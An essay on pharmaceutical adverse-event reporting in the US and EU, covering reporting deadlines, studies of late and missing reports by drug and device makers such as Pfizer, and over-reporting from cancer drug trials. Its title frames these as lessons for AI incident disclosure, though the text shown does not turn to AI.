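# Lessons from pharmaceutical mandatory safety reporting for AI developer incident disclosure

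## How drug companies are required to report harm

Drug companies must by law tell regulators when people come to harm while taking their products. Collecting, assessing and reporting such harm is called pharmacovigilance. It continues for as long as a medicine is on sale, because companies test new drugs on fairly small groups before approval, and some problems appear only once many people use them. Lawmakers have recently begun to put comparable duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. The drug industry has had such duties for more than sixty years, so its record is useful for learning what happens when the law makes companies report on themselves.

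The American reporting duty grew out of the thalidomide disaster, which the United States largely escaped. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness, and it was already approved in Canada and 20 European and African countries. The US application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary history, recounts how Kelsey judged the safety data incomplete and resisted growing pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to connect the drug with severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide toll at more than ten thousand. Manufacturers then routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on patients, and about 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide this way in an unregulated trial.

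Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which are mostly remembered for requiring proof that a drug works before it goes on sale. Clarke notes that they also required manufacturers to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly to the FDA. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence in a person using a drug, whether or not the drug caused it.

Manufacturers have more to lose from a report of harm than anyone else, since a run of reports can lead to a sterner warning on the label, falling sales or a lawsuit. Regulators still rely on them because patients and doctors who have trouble with a product tend to contact the company that made it. *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* (De, 2018), a presentation by an FDA official, puts the share of reports that arrive through manufacturers at 95%, with the other 5% coming directly from patients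 and health professionals.

Under the current US rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), reporting an adverse event is not an admission that the drug caused it, and the company can still deny that it did. This removes one reason for companies to stay silent, but they still have commercial reasons to do so.

### One report, from the phone call to the database

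Suppose a woman phones the maker of a drug she has taken for two months and says she has just left hospital, where doctors found hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. The day of her call is day zero. If her case requires an expedited report, the company must send it to the FDA as soon as possible and no more than 15 calendar days later.

A call-centre contractor may well answer the phone, but the drug company is still responsible for reporting, as the FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc. MARCS-CMS 717576* (2026), a warning letter to the Danish company's US arm, shows. Other firms named on the label, such as packers and distributors, have the same 15-day duty. They can meet it by sending every serious case to the holder of the drug's approval within five calendar days.

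The first check is whether there is a case at all. The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* lists four elements that a valid report needs:

- an identifiable patient
- a suspect drug
- an adverse event or a death
- an identifiable reporter

The woman on the phone is both the patient and the reporter, so her call easily passes the test for a valid case. A caller who has heard that "people are getting ill on this stuff" has not given the company an identifiable patient, so there is no valid case. The threshold is sensibly low, but it is also the first place where a real case can be lost. If the call handler doesn't record who the patient was, a reportable death becomes an invalid case, and nobody outside the company will know.

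Causation is missing from the list, deliberately. The US definition covers events "whether or not considered drug related", and it takes in overdose, abuse, withdrawal and the failure of a drug to do what it should. The caller might blame her liver trouble on something she ate. Her case still counts. One can see why: a single case seldom settles what caused it, and a company free to decide the question for itself would have a respectable-looking reason to leave out the awkward ones. The rule does allow that judgement in one setting. When an event comes from a study of a drug already on the market, the company owes an expedited report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was to blame. (Drugs still in trials before approval fall under a separate rule.)

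Next, staff decide whether the event was serious. Serious events include death, life-threatening events, new or prolonged hospital stays, lasting or significant disability, and birth defects. Other important medical events can also count if, in "appropriate medical judgment", they might jeopardise the patient or require intervention to prevent one of those outcomes. One of the rule's examples is a convulsion that doesn't lead to a hospital stay. The woman's case counts as serious because she spent time in hospital.

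Then they decide whether the event was unexpected, which means that the drug's current labelling does not list it, even if a pharmacologist would have predicted it. An event also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than what the label lists. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, hepatic necrosis is unexpected. The woman's case is therefore both serious and unexpected, so the 15-day deadline applies.

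Once the company adds hepatic necrosis to the label, it no longer has to file an expedited report when another patient has the same injury. It is reasonable to reserve expedited reports for new dangers, but if a known harm starts to happen more often, the FDA may learn of it more slowly, through periodic reports.

A physician or other medical reviewer then reviews the case before the company submits it. Companies set their own timetables for this review. Novo Nordisk's written procedures called for most serious cases to finish it by day 10, leaving five days to file the report. The company then files an individual case safety report electronically. The form identifies the patient by a code instead of a name and records the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose, the lot number, other medicines taken and a short medical narrative. Two fields record whether the reaction faded when the patient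 stopped taking the drug and whether it returned when the patient started again, which is about as close as a single case can come to showing that the drug caused the reaction. The form also records the dates on which the company received the information and submitted the report, so anyone with both dates can work out how late a report was.

After filing a report, the company must investigate promptly and send a follow-up within 15 calendar days of learning anything new. If the woman never returns its calls, it should keep a record of its attempts to reach her. It must keep records of every adverse event it knows about, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years.

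Adverse events that are not both serious and unexpected go into periodic reports. These are due quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that, though the FDA can return a drug to the quarterly schedule. Unlike an expedited report, which covers one patient, a periodic report requires the company to interpret the cases together. It includes the individual cases, a narrative analysis, a review of the expedited reports from the same period and a history of the actions the company took in response, such as changing the label or starting a study.

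The woman's case ends up in a public database. For years this was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which has reports going back to 1969. It held more than 14 million reports by August 2017, and more than 24 million by March 2022 according to De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which combines seven databases that cover products ranging from vaccines to tobacco and together received about six million reports a year. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

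These reports are less useful than their number suggests. De warned in 2018 that many are duplicates, that nobody has medically confirmed what they contain, and that they can't be used to calculate how often a drug causes harm, because the database does not record how many people took it without trouble. They work best for detecting events that are otherwise rare and occur soon after a patient starts the drug. Sudden liver failure in young adults would stand out, for example, but a few hundred extra heart attacks among elderly patients probably would not, because heart attacks are already common in that group. FDA reviewers therefore treat the reports as leads to follow up with other data, as Potter, Reyes and colleagues describe in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials* (2025).

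### The European version

The European Union also relies on companies to report harm, but its rules differ. The main text is still *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as amended. A successor package enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European paediatric research body.

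| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any adverse event, suspected link or not | Suspected adverse reactions |
| Due in 15 days | Serious and unexpected cases, from anywhere | All serious cases, from anywhere |
| Slower track | Other domestic cases: quarterly for three years, then yearly | Non-serious cases in the EU: 90 days |
| Clock starts | When the company first receives the information | When the company gains knowledge of the event |

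Two of these differences matter in practice. First, the European deadline doesn't depend on the drug's label, so companies must report a serious reaction within 15 days even if it is already well known. Second, Europe requires reports of suspected reactions, while the United States requires reports of events. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because a spontaneous report implies suspicion unless the person reporting specifically says otherwise, according to a presentation from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the EU's shared database, EudraVigilance. But if the liver patient insists that the drug wasn't responsible, the US rule still requires a report and the European one generally does not. A company that uses the European definition worldwide will therefore break US law, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

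Europe also regulates the company's internal organisation more closely. The US rule requires written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse events, while the directive requires every company with a marketing authorisation to have "permanently and continuously" at its disposal a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. That person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the reporting system. The authorities hold the person's name and contact details, so they know whom to contact when reports are missing.

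The company must also maintain a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes its whole reporting operation, and provide it on request. The company must regularly audit its own system and note the main findings in the file. It may remove the note only after it has fully carried out the fixes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which has applied since February 2026, adds that the file must record any major or critical departure from procedure until the company resolves it. Auditors must not be directly involved in what they audit. Contractors must agree to let both the company and the authorities examine them.

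An inspector who opens the file should therefore find the company's own list of problems it has not yet fixed. A dishonest company could leave problems off that list. It would then be breaking a second rule to hide a breach of the first, so it would have slightly more to lose, but the omission would be no easier to spot.

European periodic reports include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people have used the medicine, neither of which is on the US rule's list of contents. The number of users is only an estimate, but it helps show how common a harm is, since fifty liver injuries among ten thousand patients is a much higher rate than fifty among ten million.

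### What reaches regulators by other routes

These duties begin when a company learns of a possible harm, which gives it a reason to avoid learning. Both systems guard against this to some extent, though neither can make patients report. The US rule obliges companies to review information from any source, foreign or domestic, including unpublished papers. The directive forbids them to refuse reports from patients and health professionals that arrive electronically or by any other appropriate means.

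Patients and doctors can also report directly to regulators. In the United States they use the FDA's MedWatch programme, and health professionals do so voluntarily. EU member states must record reports from both groups and send them to EudraVigilance within the same 15-day and 90-day deadlines as companies. A state may also require its doctors to report. The EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) invites anyone with a suspected side effect to report it, even if the cause is unclear or the leaflet already lists the effect.

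Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. The standard figure comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study searched intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients. The median share of these reactions that never reached a local, regional or national reporting system was 94%. In general practice, 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the hospital studies that looked at more serious reactions, the figure was still 95%. Even when researchers looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, 85% of cases had not been reported.

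No single multiplier can convert the number of reports into the number of reactions. At the median reporting rate of 6%, each report stands for about 17 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so a report could stand for as few as roughly 6 reactions or as many as 50. The review is also twenty years old and used studies with very different methods, so its exact median is less reliable than its general finding that most reactions go unreported.

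Ignorance explains some under-reporting. A review of 21 studies, summarised in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*, found that many patients did not know reporting systems existed or were confused about how they worked. A 2009 review found that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly linked to under-reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update that review.

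None of this is evidence that companies hide reports. Much of the underreporting presumably happens before any company hears of the event, such as when a doctor treats a rash without reporting it. But it does show that a regulator could learn little by waiting for doctors and patients to write in, so much depends on whether companies pass on the few reports they get.

Companies must also monitor medical journals, and a serious and unexpected case in a published case report or formal trial starts the 15-day clock. But journal articles often leave out adverse events. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review by Su Golder of the University of York and colleagues, which compared published trial articles with unpublished documents on the same trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained any information on adverse events, compared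 with 95% of the unpublished ones. A fuller account therefore often exists, but some of it is in the companies' own study reports.

Lawsuits also prompt bursts of reports. De lists class actions and media attention among the factors that affect how many reports the FDA receives. A spike after a television story or a law firm's advertisement may reveal real injuries that had gone unreported, or it may mostly reflect the publicity. In both cases, the spike tends to come after much of the harm has occurred.

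### Deadlines, inspections, penalties and whistleblowers

That leaves pressure on the company itself. A deadline is the simplest form to check, since that only requires comparing two dates. But the check only works on reports that are submitted. It can't catch a case that a call handler wrongly threw out, because that case has no submission date.

Someone has to read a company's records to find a case it did not report, so FDA investigators review its adverse event information on site and check whether it reported what it should have. They may visit any holder of an approved application, even one that does not currently sell the drug, and the contractors who process its cases.

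Penalties are meant to make companies follow the reporting rules. The heaviest penalty in the US rule is that the FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records or make reports. This is an odd penalty for a reporting failure, because withdrawing a good drug would harm the patients who depend on it. Failing to report is also a prohibited act under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A warning letter publicly states the violations and demands correction, but carries no fine by itself. The European directive lets member states choose the penalties, provided that they are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

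Inspectors can also miss an unsent report because a company shows them the wrong records or because they visit in the wrong year. Sometimes only the employees who saw a report stall know that it was never sent. The FDA plans to use AEMS to handle whistleblower submissions as well as adverse event reports.

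## The 15-day deadline: late reports to the FDA from 2004 to 2014

In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (2015), Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic used the dates on expedited reports to measure how often companies missed the 15-day deadline over ten and a half years. Until then, nobody had known how well companies complied, though the press had reported delays.

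The sample covered reports that the FDA received from January 2004 to June 2014. It included only those that the FDA had classed as expedited, and only the first report on each case, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA*. That left just over 1.6 million reports, of which 160,383 (9.94%) arrived after the deadline. A patient had died in 40,464 of the late cases.

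About half of the late reports took more than three months to arrive, and some 40,000 took more than six. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), 5.2% of all reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2% took 91 to 180 days and 2.5% took longer.

Reports of deaths were late more often than other reports. The breakdown below combines figures from *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, and *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015), an article from Stanford's business school, where Marinovic teaches.

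| Time from company to FDA | Patient died | Patient did not die |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| More than 90 days | 5% to 6% | about 4% |

MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* reports that the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex, weight and number of other drugs, who reported the event to the company, and whether the company filed electronically or on paper. Psychiatric News gives the share of death reports that were late as 13%, which is probably the unadjusted figure.

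### Why reports of deaths arrived later

In *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, Karaca-Mandic gave Schmidt two possible explanations for late reports. At "one extreme," firms might selectively withhold bad news to protect their profits. She also said that an investigation can take longer than 15 days, and the paper itself allows that companies may spend extra time verifying deaths.

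People who know the industry favour the second explanation. A spokesperson for PhRMA, the US drug industry trade group, told the Star Tribune that companies typically check reports for accuracy and often ask the person who made them for more detail. In a publication of the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, a commentator who had worked in both the FDA and the healthcare industry blamed most delay on autopsy notes, hospital records and privacy concerns, and thought very few companies delayed on purpose.

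This could well explain some of the lateness, but it doesn't excuse it, because a company can file the basic facts on time and send the autopsy findings later in a follow-up report. Verification is also a better explanation for a report that arrives on day 25 than for one that arrives on day 200. Deaths were over-represented even among reports more than 90 days old, and the researchers told Andrews that they saw no plausible practical reason for delays that long.

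But the gap in punctuality between death reports and other reports is small. If companies had reported deaths as punctually as other events, about 8,000 to 12,000 more death reports would have arrived on time over the whole period, or 5% to 7% of all late reports. Three-quarters of the late reports involved no death. Companies might have wanted to delay some of those too, since a nonfatal liver failure can also damage a drug's reputation, but a special reluctance to report deaths can't explain most of the late reports.

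The gap may also come from differences between companies. Suppose a company that sells cancer drugs, whose patients often die, files all its reports late, whether they concern a rash or a death. It would contribute far more reports of deaths than a company that sells hay fever tablets. The pooled figures would then show a link between death and delay even if every company handled reports of deaths the same way as its other reports. The adjustments that MDedge lists do not include the company or the drug, and the Star Tribune mentions both as questions for further research.

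An FDA inspection of Pfizer provides some evidence of why reports were late. Investigators spent six weeks at the company's New York headquarters in the summer of 2009, and the FDA described their findings in a warning letter in May 2010. Between March 2006 and early December 2008, 4% of Pfizer's 80,560 expedited reports were late. Over the next seven months, the share rose to 9%. Pfizer blamed a new computer system that its staff had not yet learned to use.

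The letter gives nine examples of late reports and the reason for each. One Lipitor case was 1,141 days late because of "case processing/other". An azithromycin case was 687 days late because nobody had forwarded it to the safety office, and an amlodipine case was 438 days late because of a clerical or data entry problem. The company did not attribute any of the nine delays to waiting for an autopsy or a hospital record. Although the FDA chose the examples, and a company would rather admit incompetence than concealment, the delays look like the result of lost paperwork. It is hard to see why a company trying to hide these reports would eventually have sent them.

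Pfizer's record also suggests that more time would not have solved the problem. The FDA had given the company 30 days instead of 15 for reports on Provera, a hormone drug, and 60 days for Bextra, a painkiller no longer on sale. Pfizer missed these longer deadlines about 25 times for Provera and 220 times for Bextra. One Provera report was 1,720 days late, or nearly five years.

Rita Redberg, the editor of JAMA Internal Medicine, put more weight on enforcement. In a note published with the study, she wrote that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, and that "the lack of consequences contributes to a lack of deterrence". Her claim about disciplinary action is slightly too strong if a public warning letter counts, but Pfizer's history supports her broader point. FDA inspectors cited the company in writing for similar violations in 2004 and 2006, and its late reporting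 got worse afterwards.

Redberg suggested that the FDA might withdraw a drug's approval. A 2015 article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, *Drug Industry's Unacceptable Delays in Reporting Adverse Events To the FDA*, urged the agency to punish a couple of the worst offenders to deter others. Karaca-Mandic was more cautious, telling Psychiatric News that nobody could say how well this would work without knowing what enforcement costs. Her paper recommended the simpler change of having patients and doctors report directly to the FDA instead of to the company.

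### What the dates leave out

The researchers thought their 10% figure was probably too low. It does not include reports that companies never sent. FDA investigators found four serious cases that Pfizer had not reported, and the company submitted them only after the investigators found them. Pfizer's staff had already marked two of the cases, involving Lipitor and the cancer drug Camptosar, as serious and unexpected.

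Measuring punctuality only from submitted reports gives companies an incentive not to send overdue ones. If a company receives 100 reportable cases, sends 70 on time and forgets the other 30, its on-time rate is 100%, because only the 70 are in the database. If it later finds and submits the missing 30, its rate falls to 70%, even though its reporting is now complete.

A company can also take a case out of the 15-day category by calling it non-serious. In 2005 the FDA asked the makers of Viagra and similar drugs to send expedited reports of serious vision problems that might reflect damage to the optic nerve, and Pfizer agreed. The inspectors later found 11 such cases for which Pfizer had sent no expedited report, including ones described as "Blindness" and "Lost right eye vision". Pfizer conceded that four of the 11 had qualified but defended its handling of the rest, including a loss of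 visual acuity. The FDA rejected that answer and said the company had misclassified or downgraded the cases "without reasonable justification".

The company also supplies the date that starts the 15-day clock. If a call-centre worker hears about a death on 1 March and the safety department enters 20 March, a report sent on 30 March looks five days early when it is two weeks late. Andrews notes that the FDA has complained in its letters about companies manipulating this date as well as about downgrading. Nobody could detect either practice from the database alone. An inspector would have to compare the report with the original call record or email.

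Even an honest starting date leaves out the time before the company hears about a reaction. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a patient's reaction to the report's arrival at the FDA. For previously unknown reactions to the stop-smoking drug varenicline, the median was 173 days. After the FDA issued a public advisory about the drug, the median fell to 57 days. Publicity therefore seems to have shortened the delay by about four months, far more than the 14 days gained by filing on day 1 instead of day 15.

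### Pfizer's Chantix reports

The best-known case of serious reports sent to the FDA by the wrong route also involves varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix. The FDA approved the drug in 2006. Reports of depression, aggression and suicide soon followed, and in July 2009 the agency required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

A year later the number of reports jumped. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that monitors the FDA's data, examined the jump in its QuarterWatch bulletin *New Signals for Liraglutide, Quetiapine and Varenicline* (2011). It found that Pfizer had added more than 26,000 old varenicline cases to the database in July 2010. Most described minor problems, but 589 were serious cases from the United States, including 150 completed suicides. Some of the 589 dated back to 2006.

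Before July 2010 the database held 122 suicides in which varenicline was the main suspect. Pfizer had reported 37 of them, and patients and health professionals had reported the other 85 directly to the FDA. The new cases brought the total to 272. FDA staff had therefore decided on the boxed warning without seeing many of the suicides Pfizer already knew about. The 85 direct reports are a good argument for the direct reporting that Ma and colleagues recommended, at least for a drug that is already in the news.

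The first of two problems was the format of Pfizer's reports. Companies were supposed to enter the individual cases from their periodic reports into the database and also send a written report listing and analysing them. Pfizer had sent only the written report. The FDA therefore had the cases, but staff who searched the database for suicides could not find them. The FDA told ISMP that it had not fully realised until 2010 that some companies were doing this, and that Pfizer was not the only one.

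The second problem was that Pfizer had put the suicides in periodic reports at all. The rule requires expedited reports only for events that the label does not list, though Cohen (2011), writing as ISMP's president in *Chantix and faulty adverse-event reporting*, said that a company must send one whenever it learns of a patient's death. Pfizer had classed the suicides as expected. It had an arguable case for doing so once the boxed warning mentioned suicide, but the choice is harder to defend for the oldest 131 of the 589 reports, which dated from 2006 and 2007, before the FDA had issued its first public advisory on the drug.

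Pfizer declined to answer ISMP's questions, saying that the bulletin's data or a member of the bulletin's team might feature in future lawsuits. Thomas Moore, the ISMP scientist who led the analysis, had served as an expert witness in litigation over Chantix. Company officials did speak to Aleccia (2011) for *Smoking-pill suicides overlooked in missing reports*, and said that Pfizer had submitted its reports as required, had changed its method immediately when the FDA asked, and knew of no proof that the drug caused suicide. The FDA said that the reports had come through "improper channels" but did not change its view of the drug.

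When ISMP staff tried to establish what Pfizer should have done, they found a brief regulation, guidance from 1992, a clarification from 1997, a 2001 draft that the FDA had never finalised and a web page of unclear legal status. They found no consistent instructions for electronic reporting. Confusion over the format is therefore believable, but it would not explain why someone at Pfizer classified a suicide in 2007 as expected.

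A large trial that the FDA had required later found no significant increase in serious psychiatric events among people taking the drug compared with a placebo, and the agency removed the boxed warning in 2016. The missing reports had not concealed a proven danger, but in 2009 the FDA had to judge the risk without the trial's results and with over half of the reported suicides missing from its database.

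The 2015 study could not have detected any of this because it included only expedited reports. A suicide that Pfizer had filed as a periodic case would not have been in the sample.

### Late reports on medical devices

Karaca-Mandic and Redberg later worked with others on a similar study of medical devices, which have their own database. Device manufacturers normally have 30 days, rather than 15, to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the 4.4 million first reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and the end of 2022.

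Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time. Another 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining 15.5% (685,094 reports) had missing or impossible dates, some of which implied that the FDA had received the report before the manufacturer learned of the event. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a total of over 1.2 million late reports, but that includes the 685,094 with unusable dates. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

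The link between death and delay does not reappear in these figures. According to the press release, 1,004 of 13,587 death reports were late, or about 7%, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. These are raw percentages, and the longer deadline gives manufacturers more time to verify a death. But they are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the gap of two or three percentage points in the drug study.

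Late reports were also concentrated among a few manufacturers and devices. Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of them: Becton Dickinson for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%, according to Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025). Thirteen devices accounted for more than half. An industry-wide average would therefore have described a typical manufacturer poorly, and a regulator that wanted to reduce lateness could have started with three companies.

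Many late reports arrived in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 late reports, or 7% of all those in the study. Its manufacturer had sent other reports about the device on time throughout, then sent all the late ones in the month it announced a recall. Case-by-case verification can hardly explain that pattern. The company may have held the reports back, or gone through old complaints during the recall and decided only then that they were reportable. Everhart told Schneider that the FDA can't really stop such a spike until after it happens.

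Everhart and colleagues suggested that the FDA or an outside body regularly publish the names of the manufacturers and devices with the most late reports. This would take little work, because the data are already public, and it might embarrass some companies into filing sooner. But the list would rank a manufacturer that had just filed a backlog of old reports near the top and omit one that still hadn't filed its backlog.

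## Too many reports: expedited notices from cancer drug trials

Companies send the FDA so many expedited reports from trials of new cancer drugs that its staff struggle to find the ones that matter. Late and missing reports cause the opposite problem, leaving a regulator with too little information.

Drugs in trials come under their own rule, *IND safety reporting* in the eCFR. An IND is an investigational new drug application, which a company files before it tests a new drug on people in the United States. The duty to report falls on the trial's sponsor, usually the drug's maker. An adverse event calls for an expedited report only if it passes three tests:

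- it is serious, in much the same sense as for a marketed drug
- it is unexpected, which here depends on the investigator brochure (the document that tells the trial's doctors about the drug's risks) instead of the label
- there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it

A reasonable possibility means that some evidence suggests the drug caused the event, and the rule gives examples. One case is enough if the event is rare and drugs are a well-known cause of it, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or more cases may be enough if the event is simply unusual among people taking the drug, such as a ruptured tendon. If the event is common among the trial's patients, the sponsor has to compare how often it occurs in different groups.

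Suppose 2,000 elderly people join a trial and half of them get the drug. Forty people in the drug group have heart attacks, against 20 in the other group. Any single heart attack is weak evidence about the drug, because elderly people have heart attacks anyway, but the comparison shows that the rate was twice as high in the drug group. The FDA would learn more if the sponsor sent one page with the two totals than if it sent 40 separate reports.

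The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report, starting when it decides that a case qualifies, not when it first learns of the case. A sponsor that is slow to decide can therefore still report on time, although the rule requires it to review safety information promptly. Sponsors must report unexpected deaths and life-threatening events that meet the causation test within seven days of first receiving the information.

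Each report goes to the FDA and to every doctor who is testing the drug for that sponsor. If 100 hospitals are taking part, a useless report wastes somebody's time at each one.

### The 2010 revision

The FDA wrote the current version of the rule in 2010. In *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010), the agency said that under the old wording "there may have been over-reporting" of serious events that the drug had probably not caused, which made real dangers harder to detect.

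In 2003 the FDA proposed to define a reasonable possibility as one where "the relationship cannot be ruled out". Almost everyone who commented on the definition objected, and only three comments supported it. Critics pointed out that nobody can completely rule out a drug as the cause of an event, so sponsors would have to report almost every serious and unexpected one. Sponsors would also have to keep breaking the blind, which means finding out whether a patient was taking the drug or the comparison treatment, and doing that too often can ruin a trial. The FDA accepted these objections and dropped the definition.

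The final rule added the examples of evidence and directed sponsors not to send expedited reports of the outcomes a trial is designed to measure, such as deaths in a trial of survival, unless specific evidence suggests that the drug caused them. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, explained that this was because single cases that nobody can interpret distract doctors, ethics committees and the FDA from genuine problems.

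But the FDA also said that it had not changed the degree of certainty it required. The rule therefore gave companies that had been over-reporting a clearer explanation of the same threshold, and it set no penalty for sending too many reports.

### The audit of cancer trial reports

Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA's cancer office, the Office of Hematology and Oncology Products, received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year, or about 70 every working day. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), by Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials, examined a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found that only 22 of them, or 14%, were informative. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

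*Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) states that 38 of the 160 reports met all three tests, but 16 of those described "anticipated" events, which left the 22. The FDA distinguishes anticipated events from expected ones, and its draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021) acknowledges that people confuse the two. An expected event is one that the brochure lists because the drug is a known or suspected cause. An anticipated event is one that the patients' illness or age would cause anyway, such as a death from cancer in a cancer trial. The confusion is understandable, because a cancer death that the brochure doesn't list is officially both anticipated and unexpected.

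More than half of the uninformative reports described reactions that the drug's brochure or label already listed. Sponsors could have caught these by looking them up, a much easier test than causation, which the FDA calls the hardest of the three to apply. Meredith Chuk, who helped write the audit, told a 2017 conference that sponsors had given no judgement on causation for half of the events, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017).

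The number of expedited reports per IND rose slightly after the 2010 revision. Some of that rise may have come from new duties the revision created, such as reporting when a known serious reaction becomes more frequent. But those duties can't explain why companies were still sending so many cases that the rule had never required.

The 14% figure mainly shows how well sponsors followed instructions, because FDA officials judged the reports against the FDA's own criteria. According to the audit, useless reports "can compromise detection of valid safety signals". That is plausible, but the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers overlooked a danger.

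### Why sponsors over-report

Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, as the Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* put it. They have understandable reasons, and the audit lists liability as one. If a patient dies and the family sues, a company would much rather show that it reported an earlier, similar case than explain why it decided not to. An unnecessary report makes little work for the sponsor, because other people have to read it.

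Differences between countries' rules are another reason for the excess reports. Under an international guideline, sponsors report a case if either they or the trial doctor suspect the drug caused it. The FDA leaves that decision to the sponsor and asks it not to send cases that only the doctor suspects. A company running one trial in several countries may find it simplest to send every case to every regulator. British trial staff interviewed for *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* also described inconsistencies between sponsors and between regulators.

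Byatt, Mileham and colleagues note in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that trial doctors often misclassify events as serious or wrongly attribute them to the drug, which adds to the useless reports that sponsors pass on.

Comparing groups is also harder than forwarding single cases, because someone has to break the blind and see which patients got the drug. Sponsors also lacked clear thresholds for when a difference between groups was worth reporting, according to the audit. The FDA did not finalise its guidance on this until December 2025. According to the FDA's notice (2025), the final version reduces the need to break the blind. *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the three tests remain.

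Some evidence suggests that sponsors can do better. Chuk said in 2017 that the FDA had been contacting sponsors individually with examples of their useless reports, and that those who invested in following the 2010 rule had seen "a drastic reduction" in the number they sent. She gave no figures, and companies that invest in compliance are probably not typical. Repeating the audit would show whether the others have improved too.

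The format of the reports made the volume harder to handle. As late as 2024, sponsors were sending them as PDF files, which the FDA called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review, according to *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance* (Eglovitch, 2024). Since April 2026, the FDA has required commercial sponsors to send individual cases to its adverse event database as structured data. Useless reports should now burden reviewers less, because they can sort and count cases without opening each one.

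### Missed reports and useless reports

For marketed drugs, a company generally may not discard a patient's or doctor's report because it thinks the drug wasn't to blame. FDA inspectors found Novo Nordisk discarding reports for this reason in 2025. Suppose a company learns of 1,000 serious and unexpected events in a year, 20 of them caused by its drug. It could report all 1,000, or first remove those it thinks the drug didn't cause. A company that filtered honestly might keep 18 of the 20 real cases and 98 of the other 980. One that wanted to protect its drug might keep only 8 of the real cases and 20 of the others.

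| | Reports sent | Caused by the drug | Share caused by the drug | Real cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Honest filter | 116 | 18 | 16% | 2 |
| Self-serving filter | 28 | 8 | 29% | 12 |

The best approach depends on how many reports the regulator can handle. If its reviewers have time to read only 200 reports and pick them at random, they would find about 4 of the 20 real cases in the unfiltered pile, 18 with the honest filter, and 8 even with the self-serving filter. But if they can search all 1,000 by computer for unusual clusters, the unfiltered pile is the most useful. It also lets them go back later to cases they overlooked. They can't do that with the 12 cases the self-serving company withheld, unless an inspector finds them in its files.

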